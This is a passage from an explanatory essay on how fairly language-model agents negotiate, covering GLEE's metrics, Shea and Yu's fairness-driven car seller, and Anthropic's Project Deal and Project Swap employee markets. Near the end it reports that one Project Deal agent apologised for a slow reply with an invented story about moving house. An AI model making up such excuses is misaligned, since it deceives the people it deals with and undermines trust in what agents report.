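The midpoint lies halfway between the seller's and the buyer's values, and *M* sets the scale of prices in the game. With *M* = 100, the bicycle worth 80 to its seller and 100 to its buyer fits the rules.

| Result | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Gap | Nash product | GLEE fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
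| Sale at 87 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 91 | 0.996 |
| Sale at 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.96 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A sale that gives the seller the entire surplus scores 0.96 for fairness because the formula divides by the scale of the prices, not by the surplus, so the score varies little. Across the 12 versions of the price game that Shapira and colleagues compared, changing the number of rounds, the players' information and whether they could write messages shifted fairness by at most 2.5 points out of 100 and efficiency by up to 19.

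Shapira and colleagues give a failed negotiation the maximum fairness score because both players get the same amount, nothing. That's sensible when the seller values the bicycle more than the buyer does, since no sale should happen. When a sale would have helped both, this scoring inflates the average fairness of models that fail to agree. A model that closes every deal at a fairness of 0.75 averages 0.75, but if it closed only half of them, it would average 0.875. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this tension and also report efficiency, and a reader needs both numbers. The Nash product is zero for a failed negotiation, but it is also zero for the sale at 100, so it can't distinguish the two.

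In the shortest version of the price game, a form of ultimatum, the seller names one price and the buyer takes it or the game ends. Efficiency here is the share of games that end correctly, either with a sale at a price good for both sides or with no sale when none is worthwhile. Telling both players each other's values raised efficiency by about 7 points in the one-offer game. Letting them also exchange offers for an unknown number of rounds raised it by about 17.

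More information didn't always make outcomes more equal. When two players divided money, their splits were 3 to 4 points less fair if each knew how much delay cost the other. Economic theory suggests a reason. If the money keeps 90% of its value each round for the player who proposes first and 80% for the other, perfectly rational players would agree at once on a split of about 71 to 29, which has a GLEE fairness of 0.82. The more patient player gets more because they lose less by waiting. A model that knows its partner loses more from delay may be using that knowledge to get a larger share, though the study doesn't test this.

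In the persuasion game, fairness instead means how often the buyer avoids a bad product when the seller knows the quality and the buyer doesn't. Letting the seller write freely, rather than send only a recommendation, lowered this score in all four versions of the game, by 2 to 22 points.

### A seller that aims for the middle

Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, built fairness into the agent. Their program looks for the egalitarian bargaining solution, the deal that makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible:

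choose the deal *x* that maximises min(*x*₁ − *d*₁, *x*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two payoffs, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what each side gets without a deal. In the camping game, the players' actual deal ties with one worth 21 and 19 under this rule, because the worse-off player gets 19 in both. The rule never ranks a deal higher for shrinking the gap by taking points from P2. When the parties are negotiating a price, the rule gives the midpoint of the zone of possible agreement.

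Shea and Yu tested a program that plays the seller in a business-school exercise about a used car. The seller will take no less than $12,500 and the buyer will pay no more than $13,500, so the fair price is the midpoint, $13,000. On each turn, GPT-3.5 suggests five offers, a network trained by self-play estimates how good each one is, and the program searches a few moves ahead. GPT-3.5 then puts the chosen offer into words.

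The training reward favors the program. It equals the smaller of the two sides' gains over a failed negotiation if the program gets at least an equal share, and minus that amount if it gets less. Shea and Yu assume that each side values failure at $100. If the program is the seller, a price of $13,200 leaves it $600 better off than failure and the buyer $200 better off, for a reward of +200. At $12,800 the gains are reversed and the reward is −200. The reward is highest at an equal split, and an uneven deal is penalized only if it favors the other side.

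The selling agent can't compute the true midpoint between the two sides' limits because the buyer's limit is hidden. After each exchange, it estimates the surplus as the difference between its own latest offer and the buyer's, or between its latest offer and its own limit if the buyer has offered less than that limit. In effect, it aims for the midpoint between the two offers, so the outcome depends on both sides' opening prices.

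The table shows results for 100 simulated negotiations per seller against a GPT-4 buyer. A fairness score of −0.57 seems to mean that the two sides' gains differed by about $570 on average.

| Seller | Average price | Average fairness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $12,644 | −0.88 |
| Trained on Craigslist sales, by reinforcement learning | $13,224 | −0.68 |
| Trained on Craigslist sales, by imitation | $12,978 | −0.59 |
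| GPT-4 | $12,968 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4, with a prompt improved by self-play | $13,242 | −0.54 |
| Vicuna-13b, trained on GPT-4's negotiations | $13,156 | −0.53 |
| Fairness-driven, without the search | $13,042 | −0.36 |
| Fairness-driven | $13,062 | −0.12 |

GPT-4's average price was $32 from the midpoint, closer than the fairness-driven seller's, but its typical deal was far more lopsided. Some of its deals heavily favoured the seller and others favoured the buyer, so they cancelled out in the average and made GPT-4 look like the fairer seller.

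Thirty people then bargained with both the fairness-driven seller and GPT-4. Fairness averaged −0.30 with the fairness-driven seller and −0.61 with GPT-4, a statistically significant difference. People rated the fairness-driven seller 4.10 out of 5 as a negotiator and 3.93 for seeming human, and they rated GPT-4 3.97 on both. With only 30 people, these differences in ratings are too small to mean much.

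People got a worse deal from the fairer seller. GPT-4 sold to them at $12,702 on average, which left them about $798 of the $1,000 surplus. They paid the fairness-driven seller $13,032 and kept about $468. The fairness-driven seller's deals were more even because it gave away less of the surplus than GPT-4, which was a weak seller. If both programs had played the buyer, an equal split might have given people a better deal.

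Shea and Yu also removed conversations from the human data in which their own software or GPT-4 misread or misstated a price. This removed every case where their program sold below its limit. They also excluded negotiations that people abandoned when a profitable price was on offer, all of them with GPT-4, because they considered leaving irrational or a misunderstanding. But people do reject profitable offers that feel unfair, and an experiment about fairness needs to count those rejections.

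The program also has a weakness that a patient buyer could use. On the last turn it offers $12,600, $100 above its limit, to make sure of a deal, so a buyer who knows this and stalls until the end gets $900 of the surplus. Shea and Yu accept that opponents could exploit their method, and their proof that it reaches the equal split on average relies on strong assumptions about the opponent and about how well the program estimates the surplus.

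### People against language models

GLEE also compares how much people and language models gain for themselves. Shapira and colleagues had 3,405 people play against the models and used a regression to adjust for differences between the games each player happened to get. The table shows each player's own gain relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is fixed at zero.

| Role | People | Best model | Worst model |
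|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing money, proposes first | 6.6 | 1.4 | −6.9 |
| Dividing money, responds first | −17.1 | 2.6 | −1.5 |
| Haggling, seller | −26.6 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Haggling, buyer | −14.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Persuasion, seller | 20.5 | 6.3 | −0.1 |
| Persuasion, buyer | 54.8 | 28.3 | 0 |

People did either better or worse than every model, depending on the role. They did best where one side knew the product's quality and the other had to decide whether to trust a message, and they lost badly when haggling over price. A failed sale counts as zero gain, so the haggling result could come from poor prices or missed sales.

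When dividing money, people did well if they made the first offer and badly if the model did. Shapira and colleagues suspect anchoring, the tendency to judge later numbers by the first one. The correlation between the opener's first offer and final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person, but only 0.18 when a person opened against a model. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would people accepting the opening offer, because the first offer would then be the final payoff.

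These 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025. Later models may negotiate better, although the coached students in PieArena did about as well as GPT-5 when they negotiated a job offer against it. The results also depend on which models are paired. Mistral Large ranked 11th of the 13 overall as the first player in dividing money, but it was the best choice for that role against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

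### Project Deal: a stronger agent for some

In these experiments the researchers assigned the goods and their values, whereas Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude, in interviews of under ten minutes, what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without human intervention or approval.

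Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and participants didn't know that the models differed. Agents in the one real run, which used only Opus, made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods.

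The random assignment makes this a good test of what a stronger agent is worth. People did better with Opus on most measures.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received, as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid, as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
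| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

(The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made none.)

The price effects compare sales of the same item across runs and come to about 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus, which asked for $60 and let interested buyers bid it up, and for $35 with Haiku, which asked for $40 and came down.

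Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the buyer effect in the table, but the raw averages cover different goods, so the table is the better guide. Anthropic notes that the table's estimates may still be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, since agents chose which deals to pursue.

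### Did people notice?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that the people with the weaker agents got worse deals and didn't seem to notice.

Averaging ratings on a scale like this has the same problem as averaging GPT-4's car prices. Ratings of 2 and 6 average to 4, just as two ratings of 4 do, so an average near the middle can't show whether individual deals seemed balanced. The average distance from 4 would have been more informative.

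The survey also asked people to rank the four bundles of goods that their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. That isn't significantly different from an even split, but with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model's result to reach significance. The data therefore don't rule out that a modest majority could tell the difference.

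People may also have had good reasons to prefer the Haiku bundle. Anthropic counted deals and dollars, but people ranking bundles also care about the items in them. Someone whose Haiku agent overpaid by $2 for a book they wanted may be happier than someone whose Opus agent got a bargain on a lamp.

The participants saw four versions of the same week side by side, and most of the price differences were a few dollars. People in a real market would see only one result, so they would have even less chance of finding out that a better agent could have got more.

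In Project Deal, which had 782 deals, bargaining instructions made less difference than the model. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After accounting for that, the advantage was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less. The warmth and dominance of a prompt did affect results in the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, but that study was more than 200 times larger than Project Deal.

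Project Deal also had problems in the negotiation process that don't show up in prices. One agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home, which Anthropic says the agent made up. The employees were volunteers trading with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice for that reason, so strangers or companies might bargain much harder.

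### Project Swap: what the agent doesn't know about its owner

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the other agents. Each person also ranked ten books, which let the researchers check how well the agent understood that person.

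The agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents ordered about 27 correctly. That is only about five more than chance, though Anthropic calls it surprisingly good for such a short chat.

The agents traded well on the information they had, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their owners. When the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

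This result complicates all the outcome-based tests in this section, because each depends on what a deal is worth to each side. In CaSiNo the researchers set those values, so the figures 19 and 22 are exact. An agent trading for a real person can only estimate them. If it ranks its owner's wishes correctly 61% of the time, it can reach a division that is envy-free by its own estimates and still get its owner the wrong book.
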